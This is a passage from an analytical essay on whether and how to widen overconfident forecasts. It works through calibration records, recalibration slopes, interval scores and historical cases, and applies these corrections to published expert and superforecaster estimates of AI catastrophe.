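There is good evidence that overconfidence is common, but its extent varies among forecasters. The weather forecasters and tournament participants had little of it, while *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, a study of two forecasting sites, found it very common among newer or less dedicated forecasters. This suggests that feedback can reduce it. Forecasters of catastrophe get no feedback on the forecasts that matter, so they are closer to Alpert and Raiffa's subjects than to meteorologists. Many of them have practised on other questions, but that may not help enough.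 In the existential risk tournament, superforecasters gave the AI outcomes that actually occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from domain experts.

Not all the misses in these records are faults of judgement, since UN demographers could not have foreseen particular wars. Shlyakhter says only that the similarities between fields "might indicate" some common human thought processes. If the large errors come instead from unknown flaws in models, their size should depend on how well people understand the subject. That humans also made the AI forecasts would then be a weak reason to widen their ranges by a factor taken from physics.

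The evidence is weaker for the premise that errors are similar in size. Shlyakhter's projections need about twice as much widening as his measurements. The errors in his fields may have similar shapes partly because he left out population and measurement errors beyond ten standard errors. Bailey's fields differ most in how often such large errors occur. The share of differences beyond five standard errors is about 17 times as high in interlaboratory tests as for stable particles, and the share beyond ten is about 84 times as high.

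Seven of the 95% factors reported earlier come from separate data: 1.8 for medicine, 1.9 for particle physics, 2.0 for nuclear physics, 3.7 for fundamental constants, 4.1 for population, about 4.5 for energy and 4.6 for interlaboratory tests. Their geometric mean is 3.0. If these seven were a random sample of fields, the factor for an eighth field would have a 95% range from about 1, which means no correction, to about 9, which is larger than any of the seven.

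Forecasts of yes-or-no events also vary in reliability. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports that forecasts on about a million resolved questions from four platforms generally matched how often events happened. But forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, and AI catastrophe would be a highly consequential area.

Even if both premises were true, someone's errors about how fast AI improves wouldn't determine their errors about its dangers. In the existential risk tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between how accurate participants were on the resolved questions and how high they estimated long-term risks to be. A good record of predicting benchmark results is therefore little help in deciding whose estimate of catastrophe to trust.

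A few forecasts in Epoch AI's survey are closer to the subject. Participants estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' dangers in several categories during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which had about a 12% chance of happening if the forecasts were right and the events independent. This is slight evidence that people underestimate how soon dangerous capabilities appear. It isn't evidence about catastrophes, because a rating describes what a model could help someone do, not what anyone has done with it.

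### How much a small record can show

Suppose somebody collected twenty 90% ranges about AI, of the right kind and from the right people, and eight of them missed. The factor would again be 1.95. But if the actual coverage were as low as 36%, twelve or more of the ranges would still hit 2.5% of the time, and if it were as high as 81%, twelve or fewer would hit just as often. Those coverages give factors of 3.5 and 1.3. The table shows how slowly this uncertainty shrinks as the number of ranges grows, with the share of misses held at 40%.

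| 90% ranges checked | Misses | Plausible actual coverage | Plausible factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 36–81% | 1.3–3.5 |
| 200 | 80 | 53–67% | 1.7–2.3 |
| 2,000 | 800 | 58–62% | 1.9–2.0 |

The calculation assumes independent misses, and AI forecasts are far from independent. A single unexpected advance, such as models that reason at length before answering, can raise the scores on mathematics, programming and science in the same year. If the correlation between any two misses is ρ, then n ranges contain about as much information as

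n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With twenty ranges and a correlation of 0.3, that is three. The tournament's four AI questions all concern the abilities of AI systems over the same three years, so they may amount to little more than one observation.

Bailey's 41,000 measurements give factors with almost no sampling error, but more measurements from particle physics would not make its factor more relevant to AI. On the logarithmic scale, the factor from twenty independent ranges has a standard error of about 0.26, compared with about 0.46 for the average of the seven fields when it is used as a guess for a new field. Twenty independent ranges about AI progress would therefore be a better guide to other ranges about AI progress than all the physics data together, and even seven would be about as good as the physics data. If their misses were strongly correlated, though, the twenty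 would be a worse guide than the physics data.

### Pooling records

An analyst can average several records instead of choosing one, weighting each in proportion to 1/(standard error)². This weighting is best if the errors are independent and she has measured them correctly. For the twenty hypothetical AI ranges, the weights would be 76% on their own factor of 1.95 and 24% on the seven-field average of 3.0. Averaging the logarithms of the factors with these weights gives a pooled factor of 2.2. If the twenty ranges are so correlated that they carry only as much information as three independent ones, the weight on their own factor falls to 32% and the pooled factor rises to 2.6.

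These weights are justified only if AI forecasting is like another draw from the population that produced the seven fields. This is the exchangeability assumption again, applied to fields instead of cases. One reason to doubt it is that researchers can calculate a factor only where outcomes are observed and recorded. Those conditions also help people learn to state their errors better, so forecasters in fields without records may be systematically worse at it.

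As a partial check, we can predict each of the seven factors from the average of the other six. The predictions are off by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8, which is tolerable for a rough correction. But the factors fall into two clusters, three near 2 and four near 4, and the average of 3.0 describes neither. If we knew why some fields are in the upper cluster, we could place AI with more confidence. The difference between forecasting and measuring doesn't fully explain the split, because the upper cluster includes interlaboratory tests and fundamental constants, which are measurements. Seven fields are too few to test a more complicated explanation.

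The step from AI progress to AI catastrophe adds another source of error, and there are no past AI catastrophes against which to test a correction for it. An analyst can give more weight to the error record for reactor accidents because they are disasters, or to the record for benchmark forecasts because they are about AI, but no outcome can show that she weighted them badly. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for new kinds of forecasting tournament, attributes stalled debates about the long term to the lack of reliable ways to weigh conflicting claims, and people who disagree about the danger of AI will probably disagree about the weights as well. The analyst should at least choose the weights before seeing how they affect the estimate. If she can't defend any particular set, she can calculate the correction separately from each record and publish all the results, so that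 readers can see how much the estimate depends on the choice.

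## How far the correction moves published estimates of AI catastrophe

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists published estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. They run from below 0.01%, attributed to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, attributed to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of this gap is disagreement, but the estimates also concern different events, deadlines and conditions. Each estimate has to be reported with these details, because a correction on the log-odds scale changes a 0.1% estimate far more than a 10% one, even if the first is lower only because it concerns a narrower event or an earlier deadline.

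### The events, the deadlines and the respondents

The most precisely defined recent estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, its members estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, reports that the median expert gave this a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4% for the same years.

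*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) also reports the panel's estimates for particular speeds of AI progress. In the slow scenario, where AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, where AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures were 1% and 10%.

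AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer in the latest survey was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023, and about a tenth replied. It collected their answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such conferences and journals.

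The highest figures come from individuals, and their wording matters even more. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. According to *Will AI kill us all* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without naming a deadline, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

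| Respondents | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's median superforecaster, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.1%, 0.88%, 2.4% |
| Panel's median expert, 2026 | The same | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.3%, 2%, 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | More than 10% |
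| Geoffrey Irving, 2026 | Extinction | None stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, 2026 | Extinction, if there is no regulation or slowdown | Three years | 70% |

Some widely reported figures concern much smaller disasters. MIT Sloan (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 categories of AI risk. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for 18 of the 24, assuming nobody acts to reduce the risks over the next five years, according to *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken*. On the study's severity scale, published by MIT FutureTech, catastrophic outcomes include some purely financial losses and any event that causes at least a million deaths. The panel's threshold of 10% of humanity is about 800 times as many deaths.

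The existential risk tournament of 2022 asked about disasters from any cause. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. These figures are upper limits on the estimates the same forecasters could consistently have given for AI alone.

Estimates can depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the dangers of AI. The question was adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which the median answer was 5%. Before the event, the median audience member chose the 40% to 60% band. The audience was self-selected, and the question also differed slightly, with an added remark about AI development continuing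 unimpeded.

### A spread of opinions is not a range

All the estimates in the table are single probabilities, with no range to show how unsure any one person was. The surveys do show how much people disagreed. In AI Impacts' survey, 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. A normal curve fitted to those two figures on the log-odds scale has a median of about 10% and a standard deviation of about 1.7. Its mean is 18%, the same as the mean of the actual answers, so the curve describes the disagreement well.

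That 1.7 measures how much the researchers disagreed, not how uncertain each of them was. Doubling it would raise the mean from 18% to 28%, but only by exaggerating their disagreement. The spread would be large if half had said 1% and half 50%, even if each was quite sure, and it would be zero if all of them had guessed 10%. Murphy and colleagues found a roughly equal split between individual uncertainty and disagreement, but that is an average over many subjects, so we can't use it to set a range for one person's estimate of catastrophe.

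Widening therefore requires an assumed range. The forecaster in the earlier example gave a 90% range of 0.01% to 1% around her estimate of 0.1%, a factor of ten in the odds each way. The same factor gives a range of about 1% to 53% around an estimate of 10%, and 19% to 96% around an estimate of 70%. These ranges seem reasonable for guesses about an unprecedented event, but assuming wider or narrower ones would change the results.

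### The corrected figures

The next table applies the same corrections to a low, a middle and a high estimate. The corrected figures are illustrative arithmetic on the published estimates, not forecasts from a survey or panel. The table shows the corrected probability for the two recalibration slopes, without averaging over the remaining uncertainty, and the mean of a normal curve on the log-odds scale for the widened ranges.

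| Correction | Superforecasters, by 2030 | AI researchers, no deadline | Williams, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 10% | 70% |
| Slope of 0.5 towards 50% | 3.1% | 25% | 60% |
| Slope of 0.5 towards 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.33% | 1.5% |
| Assumed range, not widened | 0.26% | 16% | 65% |
| Assumed range doubled | 2.0% | 25% | 60% |
| Assumed range quadrupled | 12% | 35% | 56% |

Doubling the range makes the lowest estimate 20 times as high and the middle one 2.5 times as high, but it lowers the highest. Quadrupling it makes the lowest estimate 120 times as high. People usually recommend this correction as a form of caution, but it would make Yampolskiy's outlook more hopeful. His 99.9% is as far above 50% as 0.1% is below it, so quadrupling its range would reduce it to 88%.

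For 10% and 70%, doubling the range gives the same answers as a slope of 0.5 towards 50%. This is because averaging over a normal curve is itself much like applying a slope. If the curve has a standard deviation of s on the log-odds scale, then

log-odds of the mean ≈ log-odds of the median / √(1 + πs²/8)

For the doubled range, s is 2.81, so the divisor is about 2.02 and the slope is 0.49. For the quadrupled range, the slope is 0.27. The approximation is less accurate for very small probabilities. At 0.1%, it gives 3.2% for the doubled range, when the correct figure is 2.0%. The approximation also shows that an analyst who widens a range and averages over it has chosen 50% as her anchor, even if she never mentions one.

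With an anchor of 0.01%, all three estimates fall, and Williams's 70% becomes 1.5%. An anchor of 1% raises the lowest estimate to 0.32% and lowers the others to 3.2% and 13%. Nobody has a record that would justify 0.01%, 50% or any other base rate for AI catastrophe.

A slope of 0.5 is also a severe correction. The record of the geopolitical tournaments implied a slope of about 0.87, which changes the three estimates to 0.25%, 13% and 68%. Only the lowest estimate moves enough to matter much.

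### Why the camps move closer together

The highest estimate in the table is 700 times the lowest. Moving the estimates towards 50% with a slope of 0.5 reduces that ratio to 20, and using the quadrupled range reduces it to about 5. These smaller ratios are not evidence that the two sides agree more than they thought.

Suppose two people's estimates have log-odds of L₁ and L₂, and an analyst pulls both towards an anchor A with a slope of b. The difference between the corrected values is

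(b × L₁ + (1 − b) × A) − (b × L₂ + (1 − b) × A) = b × (L₁ − L₂)

The anchor cancels out, so the gap between two people's estimates is multiplied by the slope b, whatever each person knows. A slope of 0.5 halves every disagreement on this scale, including one between a careful expert and someone who picked a number at random.

The same arithmetic also shrinks differences between the same experts' estimates for different scenarios. The panel's median expert gave a 0.08% chance of catastrophe by 2030 with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress, about 12 times as much. With a slope of 0.5 towards 50%, these become 2.8% and 9.1%, only a little over three times as much. The correction removes most of the relative increase in risk that the experts attributed to faster progress, although nothing in the record of past errors suggests that they were wrong about it.

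If everyone on both sides is equally overconfident, the smaller gap is the right one, because overconfident people exaggerate their differences. But groups differed greatly in how well they had forecast AI progress (see the last section), and a correction that gave each group its own slope might widen the gap. For example, leaving Williams's 70% alone while lowering the superforecasters' 0.1% with a slope of 1.73, as one would for an average that is too cautious, makes Williams's estimate more than 100,000 times theirs.

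### Correcting one question changes the answers to others

The panel's experts estimated the probability of the same catastrophe by three deadlines, which allows a consistency check. Their estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100 both imply a risk of about 0.07% a year. Correcting with a slope of 0.5 towards 50% raises the figures to 5.2% by 2030, 12.5% by 2050 and 19% by 2100. These imply a risk of about 1.2% a year until 2030 but only 0.15% a year after 2050, a drop the experts did not forecast. The drop appears because probabilities are smaller for shorter deadlines, and the correction raises small probabilities by the largest factor.

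If the analyst corrects the yearly risk instead, a slope of 0.5 turns 0.07% into 2.6%, which adds up to an 86% chance of catastrophe by 2100. The same slope gives 19% when she applies it to the risk over the whole century. Most of the evidence about slopes comes from tournaments whose questions had deadlines a few months away, so it gives little guidance on which period to use.

The correction causes similar trouble when applied to disasters of different sizes. The panel also estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave this 70% and the median expert 62%, though superforecasters were less worried than experts about the much larger catastrophe. The superforecasters' 70% and 0.88% imply that if there is an AI disaster of at least the smaller size by 2050, there is about a 1.3%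 chance that one will kill more than a tenth of humanity. Correcting both figures with a slope of 0.5 gives 60% and 8.6%, which raises the implied chance to 14%. Accepting the corrected figures therefore means believing that small disasters are less likely than the superforecasters thought, but that far more of them will turn into global ones.

An analyst can avoid these contradictions by correcting one quantity, such as the yearly risk, and deriving the rest from it. She then has to defend her choice of quantity, because it affects the result as much as the slope does.

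### The case for correcting small estimates

A mistake in a small probability can change whether anyone acts. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of the world's roughly 8 billion people would kill 800 million. At a probability of 0.1%, that is 800,000 expected deaths, and at 2% it is 16 million. A government might reasonably treat the first figure as one risk among many and the second as an emergency. But correcting 70% to 60% should hardly change policy, since either probability would justify drastic measures.

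This argument depends on thresholds for action, and it is weaker if only expected deaths count. Doubling the range adds 1.9 percentage points to the lowest estimate but 15 points to the middle one, so it adds more expected deaths to the middle estimate if the two concern equally large disasters. The correction matters most for low estimates only where a low estimate would lead people to ignore the risk. Even an uncorrected estimate of 0.1% probably should not lead them to do so. According to Insider.gr's account of the Bloomberg article, a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a disaster within four years is far from reassuring, and people go to great lengths to avoid much smaller risks.

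Inconsistent answers in these surveys are also evidence of large errors, even before the outcomes are known. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave this a 50% chance by 2042. When it asked instead when every occupation would be fully automatable, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors don't know why the gap is so large, though the definitions differ somewhat. If the two events are nearly the same, at least one of the dates is wrong by decades. Answers about extinction also vary with the wording, though less so. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, found that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question.

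Inconsistent answers are a good reason to doubt the precision of the estimates, but they don't show whether the true risk is higher or lower. They also don't show that the researchers were overconfident, because a researcher may have been unsure of the answer and given, say, 2042 with a range of a century on either side.

### Doubt that the estimate already contains

A correction for overconfidence is meant for forecasters who haven't allowed for their own possible errors, but some may already have done so. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". In the same interview he said that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). His 10% seems to reflect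 an admission that he has no reliable model, rather than a model whose flaws he has overlooked. Raising it to 25% because he might be wrong would count the same uncertainty twice.

The size of this mistake is easy to calculate in an invented case. Suppose a forecaster has a detailed account of how AI will develop, and it implies a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. She thinks there is a 5% chance that her account is badly wrong, in which case she would put the risk at 20%. Her overall estimate is

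0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.1%

She publishes the 1.1% without explaining where it came from. An analyst who applies a slope of 0.5 towards 50% gets 9.5%. If he had known about the 0.1% and corrected only that, he would have got 3.1%. Her own allowance for error had already multiplied the estimate by eleven, and his correction multiplied it by almost nine again.

The panel's answers suggest that its members already average over at least their uncertainty about how fast AI will progress. The median estimate of 5% by 2100 lies between the medians of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress. An expert who considered only those two scenarios would reach 5% by giving the slow one a probability of 62.5% and the rapid one 37.5%. This is only weak evidence, because medians from separate questions needn't combine this way. But if the 5% is such an average, widening it to account for the unknown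 speed of progress would count that uncertainty twice.

A defender of the correction can reply that people allow for doubt, but not enough. The laboratory evidence supports this, since overconfidence persists even among people warned about it. The reply is good for a forecaster whose estimate comes mostly from one argument. It is much less convincing for a figure like Hinton's, which has no underlying calculation to apply the extra doubt to, and 10% may already allow for too much doubt. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and considers this absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

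A survey could settle part of the question by asking separately for the chance of catastrophe if the respondent's main view of AI is right, the chance that this view is badly wrong, and the chance of catastrophe if it is wrong in that way. An analyst could then compare the second answer with how often such views have failed, and leave the other two unchanged. The panel's slow and rapid scenarios already separate estimates in this way for the speed of progress. AI Impacts asks only for the final probability, so two researchers who both answer 10% may have included very different amounts of doubt.

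### The unknown direction of the error

Even if the experts left out some doubt, it isn't clear that their estimates are too low. Most of the estimates are below 50%, so a correction towards 50% raises them, but only because 50% was chosen as the anchor. A sceptic might say that the natural starting point for a claim about the end of humanity is close to zero, and that people who have spent years thinking about a danger tend to overestimate it. The people with the highest estimates are often the ones who chose to work on the problem. SMARTmania notes that Irving and Nanda gave their figures in interviews for a project whose organisers admit that members of safety teams are heavily overrepresented in their sample.

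Superforecasters and many experts, however, expected slower AI progress than occurred. The panel gave higher estimates of risk for faster progress, so a forecaster who now expects faster progress should probably raise her estimate of catastrophe. As a rough limit, an expert who went from being certain of slow progress to being certain of rapid progress would raise her estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 from 2% to 10%. That is a large change, but it comes from a specific belief that later evidence can confirm or refute. The 10% is also well below the 19% from applying a slope of 0.5 to the unconditional 5%.

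Revisions between surveys provide a little more evidence. The median answer to AI Impacts' question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024. If we treat the later answer as better informed, as physicists do with new measurements, the earlier odds were too low by a factor of about two. This is much less than the factor of ten in the assumed range, so on this evidence that range needs no widening. But this is a poor test, because the surveys were little more than a year apart and researchers in both may have relied on the same mistaken assumptions or responded to the same news.

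The panel's figures are also medians over many people, which complicates the correction. Earlier evidence from geopolitical questions favoured moving such figures away from 50%, with slopes above 1. A slope of 1.73 lowers the median expert's 5% to 0.6%, while a slope of 0.5 raises it to 19%. The experts could be too cautious as a group and overconfident as individuals, and there is not yet an outcome, either an AI catastrophe or a century without one, to show which effect is larger.

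## Whether widening every range destroys the information in it

Enough widening makes any range useless. Once quadrupled, the forecaster's range of 0.01% to 1% has room for both the superforecasters' 0.1% and Marcus Williams's 70%. Someone who has to decide what to do about AI learns almost nothing from it. The objection to blanket widening (applying one correction to every estimate of a kind) starts from cases like this:

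1. A range informs people by excluding values.
2. A wider range excludes fewer values.
3. Blanket widening makes every range wider, including those that were already wide enough.
4. Blanket widening therefore removes information from every range.

A range helps people only if it excludes values as reliably as stated, so the premise about exclusion is too simple. The engineer's 90% range of 80 to 120 million dollars, for example, implies a 10% chance that the cost will fall outside it, but the actual chance is 40%. To find out whether widening would help, we need to measure a range's sharpness (how narrow it is) and its reliability together.

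### A score for width and misses

Shang and Haberman did this with the interval score, which they take from the statisticians Gneiting and Raftery. For a range from l to u,

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × miss

where α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the range, and the miss is zero if the outcome is inside. Lower scores are better. For a 90% range α is 0.1, so a million dollars of miss counts 20 times as much as a million dollars of width. The engineer's range scores 40 if the bridge costs 110 million and 240 if it costs 130 million.

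Suppose she moves both ends outward by 1 million. This adds 2 to her score every time, but takes off 20 whenever the outcome is still outside, so it helps only if she misses more than one time in ten. In general, widening improves the average score until the actual coverage reaches the nominal coverage, and worsens it after that.

Suppose the engineer has a careful colleague who also gives ranges of plus or minus 20 million, but whose ranges do contain 90% of outcomes. If both have normally distributed errors, the engineer's average score is 146, of which 40 is for width and 106 for misses. Multiplying her ranges by 1.95 lowers it to 98. The colleague's average score is 50, and the same factor raises it to 78, because the colleague's ranges now contain 99.9% of outcomes and are nearly twice as wide as they need to be.

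| Correction | Engineer | Careful colleague | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 146 | 50 | 98 |
| Both ranges × 1.95 | 98 | 78 | 88 |
| Both ranges × 1.56 | 105 | 63 | 84 |
| Only the engineer's × 1.95 | 98 | 50 | 74 |

If half of all engineers are like her and half are like her colleague, but nobody can tell which are which, the best single factor to apply to everyone is 1.56. It achieves about 60% of the improvement from correcting only the overconfident half. The larger factor of 1.95 is also better than no correction, as long as more than about 37% of the engineers are overconfident. Widening every range can therefore improve the group's ranges overall, even though it makes the careful forecaster's ranges less informative.

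The arithmetic gives the condition under which widening a range would help. It does not establish whether a range around the probability of an AI catastrophe meets that condition, because nobody can observe that probability.

### How people choose a width

People who give ranges that are too narrow may be trying to be useful. Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, ran three studies in which people ranked estimates by preference. For one question, participants learned that 159 countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, then compared two estimates of that number, 140–150 and 50–300. About 90% preferred 140–150, although only 50–300 contained the correct number.

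People who were content to be roughly right had good reason to prefer the narrow range. If these are 90% ranges, 140–150 has an interval score of 190, which is its width of 10 plus a penalty of 20 × 9 for missing by 9. The range 50–300 scores 250, and lower is better. The wide range scores better only if both ranges are stated with more than 92.5% confidence.

In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) compared three ways of giving ranges. They asked three groups of 43 or 44 people 42 general-knowledge questions. The first group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, choosing from scales marked in units such as decades or centuries. The second gave 95% ranges, and the third gave a best guess plus or minus an expected error.

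| Task | Typical width | Ranges containing the true value | Correlation between width and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a friend | 11.4 | 55% | 0.82 |
| 95% range | 13.2 | 43% | 0.76 |
| Best guess and expected error | 12.9 | 45% | 0.71 |

Asking for 95% confidence did not produce significantly wider ranges than asking for a casual answer. But people gave wider ranges when their errors were larger, so the widths were informative. Yaniv and Foster suggest reading such a range as a prediction of the error's size, rather than as an interval that almost certainly contains the truth.

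Yaniv and Foster also calculated how much wider each person's 95% ranges would have to be to contain 95% of the answers. The smallest factor was 5 and the median was 17. If someone guesses that the United States has 200 to 260 million people, a factor of 5 widens the range to 80 to 380 million, and a factor of 17 widens it to minus 280 million to 740 million. Students who saw such results in class said the widened estimates were worthless.

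The quantile-ratio rule would have given a factor of only about 3.5, since 43% of the ranges contained the answer. The gap between 3.5 and 17 comes from heavy tails. In the group giving 95% ranges, 5.5% of the errors were more than ten times the width of the range, and a 95% range has to reach almost that far. (Each factor depends on one person's two or three worst answers out of 42, so it is a rough figure.)

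Calling these ranges 43% ranges would make them accurate without widening them. Likewise, the engineer's range of 80 to 120 million is accurate as a 60% range. Relabelling keeps the ranges narrow and removes the false confidence, and it may be the better repair for everyday planning. It is little help with rare disasters, because a 60% range doesn't show how far out the other 40% of outcomes might be.

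Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who know little often give a more precise answer than their own confidence justifies, even when they are free to give a vaguer one. People allowed to answer "don't know" could avoid the conflict between being confident and being informative, and surveys about AI catastrophe could offer that answer too. The incentives Yaniv and Foster describe are also stronger in forecasts of AI catastrophe than usual. A forecaster gets credit for an informative answer immediately, but for an accurate one only once the outcome is known, and for a forecast about 2100 that will be too late to matter to her.

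The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern argue on similar grounds that narrow ranges do not necessarily show overconfidence. Someone asked who will win a party's nomination may name one candidate without being sure, because one name is more informative than two. If Dorst and Mandelkern are right, the laboratory record is still a good reason to widen ranges that people narrow to be more informative. It is a weaker reason to correct a directly stated probability of 0.1%, since the forecaster did not have to trade accuracy for a narrower range.

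### What a common factor keeps and what it loses

Widening every range by the same factor leaves the central estimates and their order unchanged. A range that was three times as wide as another is still three times as wide. Anyone who knows the factor can also divide by it to recover the original ranges, which is why Shlyakhter wanted analysts to state it openly.

Comparisons become less certain, however. Suppose engineers estimate that one bridge design will cost 80 to 100 million dollars and another 110 to 130 million, both as 90% ranges with independent, normal errors. The second design then has about a 0.02% chance of turning out cheaper. Multiplying the width of both ranges by 1.95 raises this to 3.7%. The higher figure is correct if the engineers were overconfident, but if they weren't, widening the ranges makes the case for the first design look weaker than it is.

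Widening every range can change which risk has the higher mean, though not which has the higher median. Take one risk with a median of 0.1%, uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and another with a median of 0.5%, uncertain by a factor of two. Their means are 0.26% and 0.55%. Doubling both ranges on the log-odds scale raises the means to 2.0% and 0.71%, so the first risk now has the higher mean. Readers also can't recover the original estimate from the mean alone. A published figure of 2.0% might come from a median of 0.1% with a very wide range, or from a well-established estimate of 2%.

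The worst loss is the distinction between careful and careless work. The engineer and her colleague both stated plus or minus 20 million, and applying the same correction to both widens each range to plus or minus 39 million. The colleague's months of checking have no effect on the published width. If that happens every time, the colleague has less reason to check.

### Safety and precision in measurement

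Physicists have long argued about whether stated uncertainties should be generous or tight. Bokulich and Parker, in *Understanding Data Uncertainty*, trace the dispute to work on the fundamental constants, where compilers had to decide what to do with measurements that disagreed. At a conference in 1970, Peter Bender argued for generous uncertainties, warning that throwing out measurements that didn't fit would make the stated uncertainties systematically too small.

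Richard Cohen and Jesse DuMond had taken the opposite view in 1965, asking "for whom is such an overestimate 'safe'?" They thought an overstated error estimate could hide a discrepancy that would have revealed new physics. Barry Taylor added that a precise value prompts people to test it. He admitted that in 1965 the compilers had kept the wrong data for the fine-structure constant, but he thought even the wrong value had been more useful than an average with a large error.

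Taylor had reason to be relaxed, because few scientists need the last decimal places of a constant, and he recalled no complaints when the values changed. Bokulich and Parker conclude that neither side is right in general. Narrow uncertainties suit basic research, where a mistake does little harm and leads to new experiments, but many policy decisions call for wide ones because an underestimate could do great harm. They also point out that allowing for unknown sources of error makes an estimate worse if those sources don't exist.

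A government choosing safeguards against AI catastrophe wants to avoid being surprised, which favors wider ranges. Researchers studying why superforecasters and AI specialists disagree need to see the disagreement, and ranges that all overlap would hide it. Publishing the stated and widened ranges side by side would serve both groups, though it would make the table longer.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

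In 1942, at an early meeting on nuclear weapons, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an explosion might start a fusion reaction in the oceans or the air and burn up the world. According to *What Is the Risk of the Impossible?* (Kammen, Shlyakhter and Wilson, 1994), Robert Oppenheimer suspended the meeting and went to warn Arthur Compton, who directed the project. A team at Los Alamos then calculated that such a reaction could not sustain itself, even on extravagant assumptions.

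In 1959 the novelist Pearl S. Buck, who had interviewed Compton, wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kammen and colleagues think Buck misquoted Compton or he misspoke. At the time, "one in a million" was a way of saying that something wouldn't happen. In 1975 a critic of nuclear weapons used Buck's figure as evidence that the danger was real, and the physicist Hans Bethe called the claim nonsense. Critics also took the Los Alamos report's call for further research, a routine courtesy in science, as a sign of worry.

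Halving the log-odds of three in a million gives 0.17%, or about one in 580. That is nearly 600 times the limit at which Compton would supposedly have stopped the project. The result involves no physics, only a rule about overconfidence applied to a figure of speech. The same correction can be applied to any number, even one that nobody calculated.

Shlyakhter co-wrote the paper with two others. His position is consistent, because his method requires a record of estimates as similar as possible to the new one, and population projections are nothing like a calculation of how fast hot air loses energy. But a defender of blanket widening can reply that calculations go wrong too, as the one for the Castle Bravo test did. No single calculation can justify the word "impossible", and some doubt was reasonable in 1942.

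The Los Alamos physicists dealt with that doubt better by allowing for error in the inputs instead of in the answer. If the reaction dies out even when every uncertain quantity takes its most dangerous value, ordinary errors in those quantities can't create a risk. The remaining danger is that the theory itself is wrong. Ord and colleagues would give that possibility its own probability, which people can debate on the evidence.

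Kammen and colleagues also compare reports of a dog, a lion and a stegosaurus running down Fifth Avenue in New York. Most people would believe the first, would want news of a zoo escape before believing the second, and would never believe the third. Someone who learns that witnesses are less reliable than she thought should find the stegosaurus even less likely. An analyst who pulls every doubtful probability towards 50% would instead raise a low estimate for the stegosaurus.

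This case doesn't settle how to treat AI, because nobody has a calculation that rules out an AI catastrophe even under extravagant assumptions. But the case is a good reason not to apply the same factor to every small probability regardless of the argument behind it.

### Tolerance limits

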